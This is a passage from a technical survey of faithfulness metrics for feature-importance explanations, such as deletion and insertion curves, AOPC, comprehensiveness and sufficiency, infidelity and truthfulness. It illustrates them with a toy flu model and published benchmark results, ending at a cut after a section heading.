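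When Fel and colleagues deleted words from film reviews, occlusion scored best of the seven methods. They attributed this to how many words each method removes while building its explanation. Occlusion removes one word at a time, whereas their own method removed about half of the words at once and often lost the critical ones. When they changed their method to remove far fewer words, it scored about as well as occlusion.

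### Areas from different models

Insertion scores in the experiment were better for ResNet50 than for VGG16, an older and less accurate network, but all four methods had better deletion scores on VGG16. Petsiuk and colleagues wrote that the scores were better for ResNet50 because it is the better classifier, which fits only the insertion results. A model that gives lower probabilities throughout will have smaller areas on both tests, which improves its deletion score and worsens its insertion score, however faithful the explanations are.

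Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues studied this problem using AOPC in *Normalized AOPC* (2024). They leave the starting point out of the average, so AOPC is the sum of the falls divided by the number of features. Their four example models each take four yes-or-no features and output 1 when every feature is on. The table gives the lowest and highest AOPC that any feature order can achieve on that input.

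| Model | Lowest AOPC | Highest AOPC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2·x1 + 0.3·x2 + 0.1·x3 + 0.4·x4 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 0.1·x2 + 0.7·x3 + 0.2·x4 | 0.35 | 0.9 |
| 0.7·(x1 or x2) + 0.3·(x3 or x4) | 0.325 | 0.6 |
| 0.7·(x1 and x2) + 0.3·(x3 and x4) | 0.65 | 0.925 |

For the first model, the best removal order is x4, x2, x1, x3. The total falls after each removal are 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, which average 0.75. The second model is also linear, and its correct explanation scores 0.9 because the model depends mostly on one feature. The last two rows are more extreme, because the worst possible order for the "and" model scores 0.65, higher than the best possible order for the "or" model.

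The ranges vary just as much for real networks. On short Yelp reviews, the highest possible AOPC was around 0.3 for one language model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be close to perfect for the first and poor for the second. Edin and colleagues found eleven studies at leading machine-learning venues that compare AOPC between models without accounting for these different ranges.

Their remedy is to rescale each score to the range available for that model and input:

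normalized AOPC = (AOPC − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

On the flu model, A's order has an AOPC of (0 + 0.6 + 0.8)/3 = 0.467, B's has 0.4, and the order x1, x3, x2 has 0.333. After normalizing, these become 1, 0.5 and 0.

Edin and colleagues tested twelve language models and eight explanation methods on five sets of texts. They ranked the models and the methods by AOPC before and after normalizing it, then measured how well the two rankings agreed, with 1 meaning they were identical. When they removed the most important words first from a set of news articles, the agreement was 0.90 for the methods but only 0.25 for the models. Over all the longer texts, the models' ranking changed more than the methods' in nine of ten comparisons. So unnormalized AOPC is usually adequate for comparing explanation methods on one model but can be badly misleading for comparing models.

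With the best explanation method, the normalized score still differed between models, at 0.75 for one trained on film reviews and 0.44 for another. Edin and colleagues suspect that the second model combines words in ways that violate the assumptions of explanation methods, but they haven't confirmed this.

Finding the limits takes a lot of computation because N features can be ordered in N! ways. Longer texts therefore required a beam search, which builds orders one word at a time and keeps only the most promising ones. This took about ten minutes for a text of 512 tokens (words or pieces of words). The news articles needed a wider search that kept 1,000 partial orders instead of 5.

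The search for AOPC's upper limit also finds the feature order that achieves it. If AOPC measures faithfulness, that order should be the most faithful explanation available, and nobody would need LIME or RISE.

### Explainers trained on the tests

Two papers from 2026 take this idea further and train neural networks to produce maps that do well on the tests. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) introduces an explainer called Ra-NEM. The training procedure picks a random number k, keeps only the k pixels that Ra-NEM ranks highest, and replaces the rest. It then adjusts Ra-NEM to keep the probability of the predicted class as high as possible. Choosing the top k pixels is all-or-nothing, so the procedure uses a smooth approximation to calculate the adjustments.

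Møller and colleagues trained Ra-NEM on 10,000 ImageNet photographs and tested it on 1,000 others. They report the insertion area minus the deletion area, so a higher score is better.

| Model being explained | Ra-NEM | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.607 | 0.568 (RISE) |
| ConvNeXt | 0.468 | 0.440 (NEMt, an earlier relative of Ra-NEM) |
| ViT | 0.506 | 0.456 (integrated gradients) |
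| VGG16 | 0.395 | 0.532 (RISE) |

Ra-NEM's average was 0.494, compared with 0.422 for RISE. It took 0.004 seconds to explain an image, while RISE took about 13 seconds. On VGG16, Ra-NEM ranked only fifth. Møller and colleagues think this is because it predicts a map without running any tests on the image, so it sometimes highlights the wrong area.

Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, train an explainer called AHA on deletion and insertion together. AHA can also refine a map by taking a few more training steps on the image it is explaining. The table gives results for ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, on 50,000 ImageNet photographs. TIS removes sets of image patches and isn't trained on the tests. MDA searches for the best-scoring order separately for each image.

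| Method | Deletion | Insertion | Insertion minus deletion | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AHA | 0.1381 | 0.6112 | 0.4731 | 0.016 |
| AHA with three refinement steps | 0.1215 | 0.6485 | 0.5271 | 0.547 |
| TIS | 0.1420 | 0.6381 | 0.4961 | 1.167 |
| MDA | 0.1556 | 0.6112 | 0.4556 | 13.645 |

Without refinement, AHA beats TIS on deletion but loses on insertion and on the difference. With refinement it wins on all three.

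There is a reasonable case for taking these wins seriously. Both explainers were tested on photographs they hadn't trained on, so to do well without refinement, they must have learned something general about which parts of an image affect the model. And for anyone who already defines faithfulness by the two areas, optimizing them directly is the obvious choice.

The refined scores are weaker evidence, because the refinement adjusts the map to do well on nearly the same test used to score it. Schinagl and colleagues also compared the methods on a measure that AHA wasn't trained for. They multiplied each image by its map, which darkens the unimportant parts, and recorded how far the model score fell, with a smaller fall being better. AHA's advantage carried over to this measure on one transformer but not another. On ViT-B/32, the average fall was 7.8% for refined AHA and 9.7% for TIS, while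 on ViT-B/16 it was 12.5% for refined AHA and 11.2% for TIS.

Schinagl and colleagues warn that an explainer free to rank individual pixels could learn to exploit weaknesses of the network, finding patterns of missing pixels that change its output for reasons unrelated to the content of the image. To prevent this when training AHA, they rank larger regions instead of pixels, vary the size and position of the regions at random, and penalize isolated peaks. These precautions are needed because a better area under the curve does not always mean a better explanation. They describe the two tests as proxies for the quality of an explanation.

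The winning maps also don't measure how much each feature matters. Møller and colleagues state that Ra-NEM's values only rank the features and don't reflect how far the model score would fall.

There may be no single order that gives the best set of features at every size. Møller and colleagues prove that the order with the largest insertion area does so if each best set contains the best smaller one. The flu model meets this condition for insertion, where the best single feature is x1 and the best pair is x1 and x3. It doesn't meet the equivalent condition for deletion. Removing the headache lowers the score more than removing any other single feature, but the most damaging pair to remove is the two fevers, so no order can be best for both one and two removals. They accept that the condition is unrealistic for many models, but argue that anyone who presents a single importance map is already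 assuming it.

The two explainers are also trained for different goals. Ra-NEM's training only keeps the top features, as an insertion test does. Møller and colleagues' formula for deletion likewise removes the least important features first, the opposite of the order in RISE's test. AHA's training both keeps the top features and removes them. On the flu model, the best order would be x1, x3, x2 for Ra-NEM's goal, with the headache above the second sign of fever, and x1, x2, x3 for AHA's, with the headache last.

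## Comprehensiveness and sufficiency: removing or keeping a chosen set

Deletion and insertion tests grade a complete ordering of the features. But an explanation of a text classifier is often just a rationale, such as a few highlighted phrases, with no ordering to grade. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, proposed two measures for rationales. ERASER is a benchmark of seven collections of text, covering tasks such as classifying film reviews and checking factual claims. The two measures are

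comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

Here x is the full text, r is the rationale, and m is the model's probability for the class it predicts from the full text. The class stays fixed, even if the model would predict a different one from the shortened text.

A good rationale has high comprehensiveness, meaning the model loses confidence without it, and low sufficiency, meaning the model is nearly as confident with the rationale alone as with the full text. The direction of sufficiency is easy to misread, and some papers, such as *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023), flip its sign so that higher is better. Both measures can be negative. Negative sufficiency means the model is more confident with the rationale alone than with the full text.

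### Cutting a rationale from a list of scores

DeYoung and colleagues apply these measures to importance scores by taking the k highest-scoring words as the rationale. They set k to the average length of the passages that people marked as evidence in the same data set. The test needs only two extra runs of the model per text, but the result can depend heavily on k.

For the flu model, explanation A is (0.3, 0.3, 0.2) and explanation B is (0, 0, 0.2). Both give the two signs of fever equal scores, and we break these ties in favour of x1.

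| Explanation | k | Rationale | Score without it | Comprehensiveness | Score from it alone | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | x1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| B | 1 | x3 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| A | 2 | x1, x2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| B | 2 | x3, x1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0 |

At k = 1, B has the better comprehensiveness and A has the better sufficiency. At k = 2, both results reverse. Removing A's two features takes out both signs of fever, so the score drops sharply. Keeping B's two features leaves one sign of fever and the headache, which together give the full 0.9.

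DeYoung and colleagues also have a version that doesn't rely on a single k. They use the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words and average the results, as in AOPC. On the flu model, averaging over k = 1 and k = 2 puts A ahead on both measures, with a comprehensiveness of 0.3 against 0.2 and a sufficiency of 0.2 against 0.3. This agrees with the deletion and insertion areas, but it hides that B is better on one of the measures at each k.

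### Necessary and sufficient conditions

In logic, a condition is sufficient for an outcome if the outcome always follows from it, and necessary if the outcome never occurs without it. At a threshold of 0.5, a reported fever is sufficient for the model to predict flu but not necessary, because a measured fever can take its place. The same can be true of any two features that can substitute for each other. If the model required both signs of fever, each would be necessary but not sufficient.

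Removing both fevers gives a comprehensiveness of 0.6, but removing either one alone gives 0, so high comprehensiveness doesn't mean that every feature in the rationale is necessary.

Keeping only the rationale is the same as removing everything else, so the sufficiency of a set equals the comprehensiveness of the remaining features. For example, {x1} has a sufficiency of 0.2, and removing x2 and x3 lowers the score by 0.2. Both measures are weaker than their logical counterparts because they use one altered input instead of all possible ones. A model might give a flu score of 0.7 for a reported fever alone but 0.2 if the patient also had a recent vaccination. The fever would have good sufficiency for a patient with a high score, even though it doesn't guarantee a flu prediction.

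The measures can conflict even without ties or explanations as odd as B. Shanklin and colleagues construct a model with four features in which adding a feature never lowers the score. With the model's scores rescaled to probabilities, one pair of features has better sufficiency than another (0.65 versus 0.70) but worse comprehensiveness (0.75 versus 0.95).

### Agreement with people is a separate measure

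ERASER also includes passages that people marked as evidence for the correct answer. DeYoung and colleagues use them to measure plausibility, or how well an explanation agrees with people. For importance scores, they use the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 if every marked word scores higher than every unmarked one. They keep plausibility separate from the two faithfulness measures, but the single-cut version of those measures still depends on the human passages, whose length sets k.

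These are the results for film reviews, with comprehensiveness and sufficiency averaged over the five sizes. Attention weights are numbers inside the network that control how much it draws on each word.

| Source of the scores | Agreement with people | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Gradients | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
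| Random | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

LIME scored best on both faithfulness measures in six of the seven data sets, while attention agreed best with people in five. LIME may have had an advantage because, like the measures, it works by removing words.

On e-SNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, attention did slightly better than random scores on comprehensiveness (0.105 against 0.081) but worse on sufficiency (0.583 against 0.487).

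DeYoung and colleagues didn't apply the faithfulness measures to models that select some of the text and classify only that. They regarded those selections as faithful by construction. Jacovi and Goldberg's example of a selector that encodes its decision in which words it selects gives reason to doubt that assumption.

### Raising the scores without changing the explanations

Hsia and colleagues showed that someone can raise both scores without improving any explanation. They put a film-review classifier inside a wrapper that detects whether a text is complete, contains only the highlighted words, or has had those words removed. The wrapper passes complete texts to the original classifier, so the predictions and explanations for real reviews stay the same. For the highlighted words alone, it outputs complete confidence in the predicted class, and for the remaining text it outputs zero confidence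 in that class.

The wrapper raised comprehensiveness from 0.18 to 0.89 when the top 10% of words were selected by attention weight. Even with randomly selected words, it raised the score from 0.01 to 0.65, well above LIME's 0.38 without the wrapper.

One reply is that the wrapped classifier is a different model, whose confidence does depend on the highlighted words being present. That is true when it classifies shortened texts, but the explanations are meant for its predictions on full texts. The trick requires changing the model, so it doesn't undermine a comparison of two explanation methods on one fixed model. It is a bigger problem for a benchmark that ranks models together with the rationales they supply, because a developer could train a model to score well.

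### Counting changed decisions

Decision-flip tests record whether the predicted class changes, not how far its probability falls. The simplest removes only the most important token and measures the percentage of predictions that change, where higher is better. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) credits this test to Chrysostomou and Aletras. According to *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), a low score suggests that the top token wasn't decisive. It could also mean that no single token was decisive, in which case every explanation would score low.

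The other version removes tokens in order of importance until the decision changes, and reports the fraction removed, with lower being better. It goes back to *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019), which found that many models changed their decision only after losing a large fraction of the items with the highest attention weights. Some of the models spread their attention over hundreds of tokens, and the paper points out that an explanation that depends on so many tokens would be hard to follow even if every one were necessary.

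At a threshold of 0.5 on the flu model, neither A nor B passes the single-feature test. Removing features in A's order changes the decision after two of the three, and in B's order only after all three, so A does better on the fraction of features removed. If the clinic raised its threshold to 0.8, removing the headache alone would change the decision under B, and A would still need two removals. The model's scores are the same at both thresholds, so a flip test partly measures how close the prediction is to the threshold.

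Comparisons between models are harder because one model's decisions may be easier to change than another's. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) adds task-specific information to attention weights. On MIMIC, a set of medical records, one version needed an average of 44 tokens to change the decision, compared with 220 for ordinary attention. But the two figures come from separately trained models, so a difference between the models could explain some of the gap.

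### Adding noise to tables of numbers

Deleting a word from a review is easy, but a loan application has no obvious way to lack an income. Agarwal, Ley and colleagues (2022), in *OpenXAI*, a benchmark for tabular data, therefore add a small amount of random noise to the features. They use two measures:

- The prediction gap on important features, or PGI, is the average of |f(x) − f(x′)| when x′ adds noise to the top k features. Higher is better.
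- The prediction gap on unimportant features, or PGU, is the same average when x′ adds noise to all the other features. Lower is better.

Both are averages over many random draws, and the reported figure is the area under the curve as k varies. Because they use the absolute value, a rise in the model score counts as much as a fall.

Noise and deletion can rank explanations in opposite orders. Suppose the flu model accepted any number for each feature, and we added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to one feature of (1, 1, 1). Noise that lowers x1 has no effect because x2 is still 1, but noise that raises x1 also raises the maximum. The model's output changes by about 0.024 on average when we add noise to x1, and by about 0.016 when we add it to x3. At k = 1, A therefore has the better PGI, although B has the better comprehensiveness.

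Agarwal and colleagues tested explanations of logistic regressions, among other models. These are results for two of their data sets:

| Method | PGI, home loans | PGU, home loans | PGI, income | PGU, income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 0.076 | 0.073 | 0.124 | 0.065 |
| LIME | 0.076 | 0.073 | 0.126 | 0.063 |
| Gradient × input | 0.046 | 0.096 | 0.062 | 0.124 |
| SHAP | 0.045 | 0.096 | 0.062 | 0.125 |
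| Random | 0.039 | 0.098 | 0.043 | 0.130 |

SHAP's results are much closer to those of random scores than to those of gradients. This is probably due more to the test than to SHAP. In a logistic regression, noise in a feature affects the output in proportion to the feature's weight, and gradients rank features by weight. SHAP and gradient × input, whose results are almost identical, both multiply the weight by a number that depends on the feature's value, which changes the ranking.

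The amount of noise also affects PGI. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (2025) considers a model that uses only the first of two features. An explanation that ranks the unused feature highest correctly gets a PGI of zero at k = 1. But the correct explanation scores higher only when the noise is large. Large noise tends to produce inputs unlike the real data, and PGI was also unstable at those noise levels.

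*Accurate estimation of feature importance faithfulness for tree models* (2024) notes that PGI can use one fixed set of important features or an average over many sets. *In-Context Explainers* (2023) applies PGI and PGU to text by removing words instead of adding noise, which makes them the absolute values of comprehensiveness and sufficiency.

### Models that generate text

At each step, a text-generating model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, then adds the chosen token to its input and repeats. A removal test therefore has to measure a change in this whole list of probabilities, instead of in a single class probability, and combine the results from many steps.

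*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) starts from two measures by Zhao and Shan, Soft-NS for sufficiency and Soft-NC for comprehensiveness. Both use each token's importance score, which is between 0 and 1, as a probability instead of selecting only the top k tokens. Soft-NS keeps a token with that probability, so a token with a score of 0.8 stays in 80% of the random draws. Soft-NC removes a token with that probability.

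The expected number of tokens kept in Soft-NS is the sum of the importance scores, so a method can do better just by giving every token a higher score. On film reviews with the model Llama, random scores kept an average of 80 words and had a Soft-NS of 0.132 (higher is better), while integrated gradients kept 18 words and had 0.089. Random scores beat six of the seven real methods, and the only method that did better than random kept 62 words.

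Huang and Chan's correction makes every method keep the same expected share of the text, π:

1. Raise every importance score to the same power α, and choose α so that the new scores average π. Scores of 0.81, 0.25 and 0.04 keep 1.1 words on average. With α = 1/2 they become 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, which keep 1.6 words. The order of the words doesn't change.
2. For sufficiency, keep each token with a probability equal to its new score. For comprehensiveness, remove it with that probability. Replace the removed tokens' internal vectors with zeros.
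3. Measure how far the next-token probabilities have moved, using the Hellinger distance, √(½ Σ(√p − √p′)²). Here p and p′ are a token's probabilities before and after the change.
4. Divide this distance by the distance that results from replacing every token with zeros. The result is the comprehensiveness score. For sufficiency, subtract it from 1, and count negative results as zero.
5. Average over 15 random draws, repeat for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95, and take the area under the curve. Higher is better for both measures.

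When the model answers with a label such as "Positive", they test the step that produces the label. For longer answers, they test every fifth token and average the results.

They compared eight methods and random scores on five data sets: two of film reviews and one each of yes-or-no questions about a passage, questions about stories, and biographies. Value Zeroing blanks out each token's internal representation and measures the effect. ReAGent uses a second language model to suggest replacement words. Grad-ELLM, their own method, combines gradients with attention. The table gives averages over the data sets for Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B.

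| Method | Llama, sufficiency | Llama, comprehensiveness | Mistral, sufficiency | Mistral, comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.493 | 0.768 | 0.461 | 0.507 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.505 | 0.887 | 0.460 | 0.517 |
| Gradient × input | 0.504 | 0.878 | 0.467 | 0.493 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.504 | 0.864 | 0.458 | 0.499 |
| Plain gradients | 0.500 | 0.878 | 0.467 | 0.490 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.495 | 0.766 | 0.463 | 0.516 |
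| ReAGent | 0.459 | 0.761 | 0.419 | 0.502 |
| Grad-ELLM | 0.487 | 0.919 | 0.454 | 0.520 |
| Random | 0.427 | 0.779 | 0.365 | 0.499 |

The correction works as intended for sufficiency, where random scores now come last on both models. No method clearly wins on that measure. Grad-ELLM has the highest comprehensiveness on both models, but there are reasons to discount its lead. On Llama, the lead comes only from the yes-or-no questions, where scores ran from about 1.6 to 2.4 because removing some of the words changed the predictions more than blanking out all of them. On the average of the other four data sets, Grad-ELLM drops to fourth, with 0.550 compared with 0.568 for Value Zeroing. Huang and Chan also used Grad-ELLM's results on these same measures to choose how many of the network's layers it uses, while they ran most of the other methods with default settings.

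Removing words from a language model's input also changes how the model uses the remaining words, because it recalculates its attention. Huang and Chan ran a second version of the test that keeps attention fixed at its values for the original text. In this version, Value Zeroing had the highest comprehensiveness on Llama, at 0.532, compared with 0.500 for Grad-ELLM.

Random scores still did better on comprehensiveness than three of the methods on Llama and two on Mistral, and they had the best result of all for Mistral on the shorter film reviews. Most methods beat random scores only when π was above 0.5, which for sufficiency means keeping more than half of the text. Huang and Chan can't tell whether this is because the models need a lot of context to do the task at all or because the methods put the top words in the wrong order.

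## Scores that must predict the size or direction of a change

Deletion curves and rationale tests use importance scores only to rank features or pick the top few. But people often read the scores as quantities. They take a score of 0.3 to mean that the feature adds 0.3 to the model's output, and a negative score to mean that the feature lowers it. Several metrics test whether these readings are correct.

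### Infidelity

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, proposed a metric that treats the scores as predictions of how far the output will change. For an explanation φ of the model f at the input x,

infidelity = E[(φ·I − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²]

- I is a perturbation, a list of the amounts to subtract from each feature, so x − I is the altered input.
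- φ·I is φ₁I₁ + φ₂I₂ + …, the fall in output that the explanation predicts.
- f(x) − f(x − I) is the fall that actually happens.
- E is the average over random perturbations, drawn from a distribution that the evaluator chooses.

Lower scores are better, and 0 means every prediction was exact. The perturbations only have to be "meaningful perturbations of interest", and Yeh and colleagues suggest several, including removing random sets of features and replacing the whole input with a noisy baseline.

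In the flu model, removing a feature from (1, 1, 1) subtracts 1 from it, so φ·I is the sum of the removed features' scores. If the test removes one feature at a time, the output falls by 0, 0 and 0.2. Explanation B, (0, 0, 0.2), predicts all three falls. Explanation A, (0.3, 0.3, 0.2), is wrong by 0.3 on each fever feature, so its infidelity is (0.09 + 0.09 + 0)/3 = 0.06. If the test removes all the features at once, the output falls by 0.8. A predicts this, but B predicts 0.2, so B's infidelity is 0.6² = 0.36. The last column of the table adds another list of scores.

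| What the test removes | A: (0.3, 0.3, 0.2) | B: (0, 0, 0.2) | (0.3, 0.3, −0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each feature alone | 0.06 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Each pair | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0 |
| All three together | 0 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

The test result depends on which features are removed because the two fevers can replace each other. Removing one feature at a time never reveals this. Removing all the features reveals only the total effect, so any list of scores that adds up to 0.8 gets a perfect result, even (0, 0, 0.8), which assigns the whole effect to the headache. When the test removes pairs of features, the only perfect list is (0.3, 0.3, −0.1), which gives the headache a negative score although a headache raises this model's output in every case.

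Yeh and colleagues prove that several familiar methods each have the lowest possible infidelity for some perturbation:

| Perturbation | Explanation with the lowest infidelity |
|---|---|
| A tiny change to one feature | Gradient |
| Removing one feature at a time | Occlusion (explanation B) |
| Removing everything at once | Any scores that add up to the total fall |
| Removing sets of features, with weights from the Shapley formula | Shapley values (explanation A) |

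The formula multiplies each score by the size of the change, so it treats the score as a slope, the change in output per unit of the feature. Many methods return contributions instead. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference with a model that forecasts someone's capital as 1.05·x1 + 10·x2, where x1 and x2 are the amounts put into two investments. The slopes are 1.05 and 10, so the next dollar should go into the second investment. But if the investor has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the investments contribute $105,000 and $10,000. An evaluator has to divide each contribution by the amount invested before using it in the infidelity formula. In the flu example, each feature's slope equals its contribution because every feature is 1 and its replacement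 value is 0.

Yeh and colleagues also designed new explanations by minimizing infidelity directly. One of them, Square, has the lowest possible infidelity when the test removes random square patches of an image. The table lists infidelity scores for that kind of removal. The scale differs between data sets, so scores can only be compared within a column.

| Method | MNIST (digits) | CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | ImageNet (photographs) |
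|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 2.38 | 15.99 | 0.25 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.88 | 16.03 | 0.24 |
| SHAP | 1.20 | 5.78 | – |
| Square | 0.46 | 2.27 | 0.04 |

Square wins by design, as Yeh and colleagues acknowledge. When they switched to the perturbations that suit Shapley values, SHAP had the lowest infidelity.

This dependence can be useful if the evaluator has a specific question. In another experiment, each image had a bird or frog on one half and a caption on the other. One model relied on the picture and another on the caption, and 16 people tried to tell from the explanations which half each model used. They were right 88% of the time with the explanation that minimized infidelity for removing one half or the other. With gradients, smoothed gradients and integrated gradients, they were right 47% to 53% of the time, about what guessing would give. The study was small, with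 about 32 answers per type of explanation, and the perturbation matched the participants' question exactly. The result supports choosing perturbations to fit the question more than it supports using infidelity with other perturbations.

### A linear surrogate in another form

Infidelity is a fidelity measure. To see this, write z for the altered input x − I, and define a linear surrogate

g(z) = f(x) − φ·(x − z)

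This is how we turned A and B into surrogates earlier. Substituting g into the formula gives

infidelity = E[(f(z) − g(z))²]

Infidelity is the average squared difference between a surrogate and the model on inputs around x, which is also what LIME's loss measures. The distribution of perturbations determines how much each input counts, as LIME's sampling and kernel do. For the flu model, averaging over all eight inputs gives an infidelity of 0.045 for A and 0.09 for B. The earlier R² values, 0.42 for A and −0.16 for B, were computed from the same errors.

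Unlike LIME, infidelity requires the surrogate to match the model at x. LIME can also fit the constant term, so its surrogate may be wrong even at x, like the global surrogate that gave (1, 1, 1) a flu probability of 1.05.

Infidelity therefore avoids the objection that importance scores make no predictions, but like fidelity, it depends on the choice of neighbours. With infidelity too, a close fit can hide bad scores. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez (2020) show this problem with LIME in *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability*. They trained a decision tree to recognise which of 12 copyists had written part of a twelfth-century Bible, and explained one prediction with LIME. With the original features, LIME ranked the features in the tree's rules at the top and gave them the right signs, but its R² was only 0.13. They then replaced three randomly chosen features with an absurd value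 of −10. R² rose to 0.39, but LIME now got some signs wrong.

### Adding up scores over sets of features

Infidelity developed from Sensitivity-n, a property Ancona and colleagues had introduced earlier. An explanation satisfies Sensitivity-n if, for every set of n features, the sum of their scores equals the fall in output when all n are removed. Its infidelity over sets of n features is then zero. B satisfies Sensitivity-1 and A satisfies Sensitivity-3, but neither satisfies Sensitivity-2.

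No list of scores satisfies all three conditions for the flu model. Sensitivity-1 requires the scores to be (0, 0, 0.2), which add up to 0.2, but Sensitivity-3 requires a total of 0.8. Ancona and colleagues prove that the five methods they compare, including occlusion and integrated gradients, satisfy Sensitivity-n for every n only if the model behaves linearly, since one number per feature can't also represent interactions between features.

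They therefore measured how close each method comes to the ideal. For each n, they removed 100 random sets of n features and computed the correlation between the summed scores and the falls in output. Occlusion was best at identifying the few most important features, but in every experiment its correlation dropped as n grew. They recommend integrated gradients and similar methods for capturing the joint effects of many features. On film reviews, a very shallow network behaved almost linearly, and all methods had nearly perfect correlations for almost every n.

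Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, use the same correlation with a single fixed n as their definition of faithfulness:

faithfulness correlation = corr(Σ φᵢ over i in S, f(x) − f(x with S replaced)), over sets S of n features

With n = 1, this is the earlier correlation test, which gave −1 for A and +1 for B on the flu model. With n = 2, the result reverses:

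| Pair removed | Fall in model score | Sum of A's scores | Sum of B's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1, x2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| x1, x3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| x2, x3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Correlation | | +1 | −1 |

The values are this extreme because there are only three pairs and two of them behave alike. But correlation also doesn't measure how close each prediction is to the actual fall. B gets the worst possible result even though it predicts two of the three falls exactly. A is wrong by 0.3 on those two but gets the best possible result, because its sums are higher where the fall is larger. Correlation isn't affected by scale either, so multiplying A by 100 would leave its result at +1 while making its infidelity very large. With n = 3 there is only one set to remove, so the correlation is undefined.

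When an input has many features, there are too many sets of them to test, so Bhatt and colleagues test a random sample and warn that the estimate may be inaccurate.

Low correlations are common. *DeepFaith* (2025) reports correlations between 0.14 and 0.19 for seven standard methods on one simple neural network, compared with 0.96 for an explainer trained partly to maximize the correlation. So lists that score well on that network exist, but the standard methods don't produce them because they were designed for other goals.

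### Several tests called monotonicity

*One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (2019), which describes the explanation toolkit AIX360, defines a test of monotonicity. The test starts with an emptied input, restores the features with positive scores from least to most important, and checks that the probability of the predicted class rises each time. For A, the flu score goes from 0.1 to 0.3, 0.9 and 0.9. B has only one positive score, so its flu score goes from 0.1 to 0.3. Restoring a feature never lowers this model's score, so every possible list passes if ties are allowed. If they aren't, A fails because restoring the second fever adds nothing.

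Mollas and colleagues describe a version of monotonicity that restores the most important features first and computes a correlation between the scores and the predictions. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez use the same name for a different test. They hide one feature at a time, calculate the average prediction error over the values that feature could take, and compute the rank correlation between these expected errors and the absolute values of the scores. In the flu example, hiding either fever causes no error but hiding the headache does, so the result is −1 for A and +1 for B. Subhash and colleagues see a common idea behind such tests, that features with larger scores should have more impact, but a monotonicity result can't be interpreted without knowing which definition was used.

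### Truthfulness: does the output move the right way?

Mollas and colleagues had complained that fidelity wasn't user-centric, so they designed a metric around what a user might try. In their example, a bank's model gives a loan applicant a score of 70, and she needs 75. The explanation shows that her co-applicant, a friend with an income of $1,000, had a small influence on the result. She applies again with her mother, who earns $1,200, and expects a slightly higher score. The score is still 70, so she concludes that the explanation was untruthful.

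The metric, truthfulness, works as follows:

1. Raise one feature slightly and record the model's output. Then lower it slightly from its original value and record the output again.
2. If the feature's importance score is positive, the output should rise when the feature rises and fall when it falls. If the score is negative, the output should do the opposite. If the score is zero, the output should stay the same both times.
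3. Count the score as truthful only if both results are as expected.
4. Repeat for every feature, and report the share of scores that are truthful.

For words, the test only removes the word, since there is no obvious way to increase it.

In the paper's worked example, the model's output is 0.70 and a feature with the value 1 has an importance score of 0.5. Raising the feature to 1.21 raises the output to 0.85, as expected. Lowering the feature from 1 to 0.85 leaves the output at 0.70, so the score is untruthful.

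The paper's formula doesn't quite match this verdict. It includes a tolerance, δ, so that tiny errors don't count. An output counts as falling unless it rises by at least δ. If δ is above zero, an output that doesn't change therefore counts as falling, and the score of 0.5 would pass. If δ is zero, that score fails, but so does every importance score of zero, because the formula then requires the size of the change to be less than zero, which is impossible. The tolerance has a large effect in practice. On medical notes averaging 48 words, raising δ from 0 to 0.0001 cut the number of untruthful scores for integrated gradients from 21.2 to 4.3 per note.

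Mollas and colleagues first checked the metric on linear networks, using the networks' own weights as the explanation. It found no errors on three of four data sets. On satellite images, it wrongly rejected an average of up to 1.29 of about 30 image regions, because some pixels were already close to the maximum or minimum brightness and couldn't be changed as much as the others.

They then tested explanations of non-linear networks. The table shows the average number of untruthful scores per input for one set of networks, so lower is better.

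| Data | Features | Integrated gradients | LRP | LIME | Random | Combined method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engine sensors | 14 | 4.09 | 7.41 | 11.46 | 8.34 | 2.87 |
| Credit card applications | 12 | 4.45 | 4.26 | 6.49 | 5.59 | 1.36 |
| Hurricane damage (images) | 29.7 | 18.09 | 15.35 | 20.73 | 19.29 | 11.70 |
| Brain scan reports | 48.3 | 4.31 | 4.17 | 4.33 | 5.16 | 0.50 |

LIME did worse than random scores on three of the four. For each feature, the paper's own combined method chooses among the scores from the other four columns that have already passed the truthfulness test, and uses zero if none has. It should therefore win on the same test. Leaving out the random scores made it worse, raising its errors on credit card applications from 1.36 to 2.37, because random numbers supply extra signs to choose from.

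### When no sign is right

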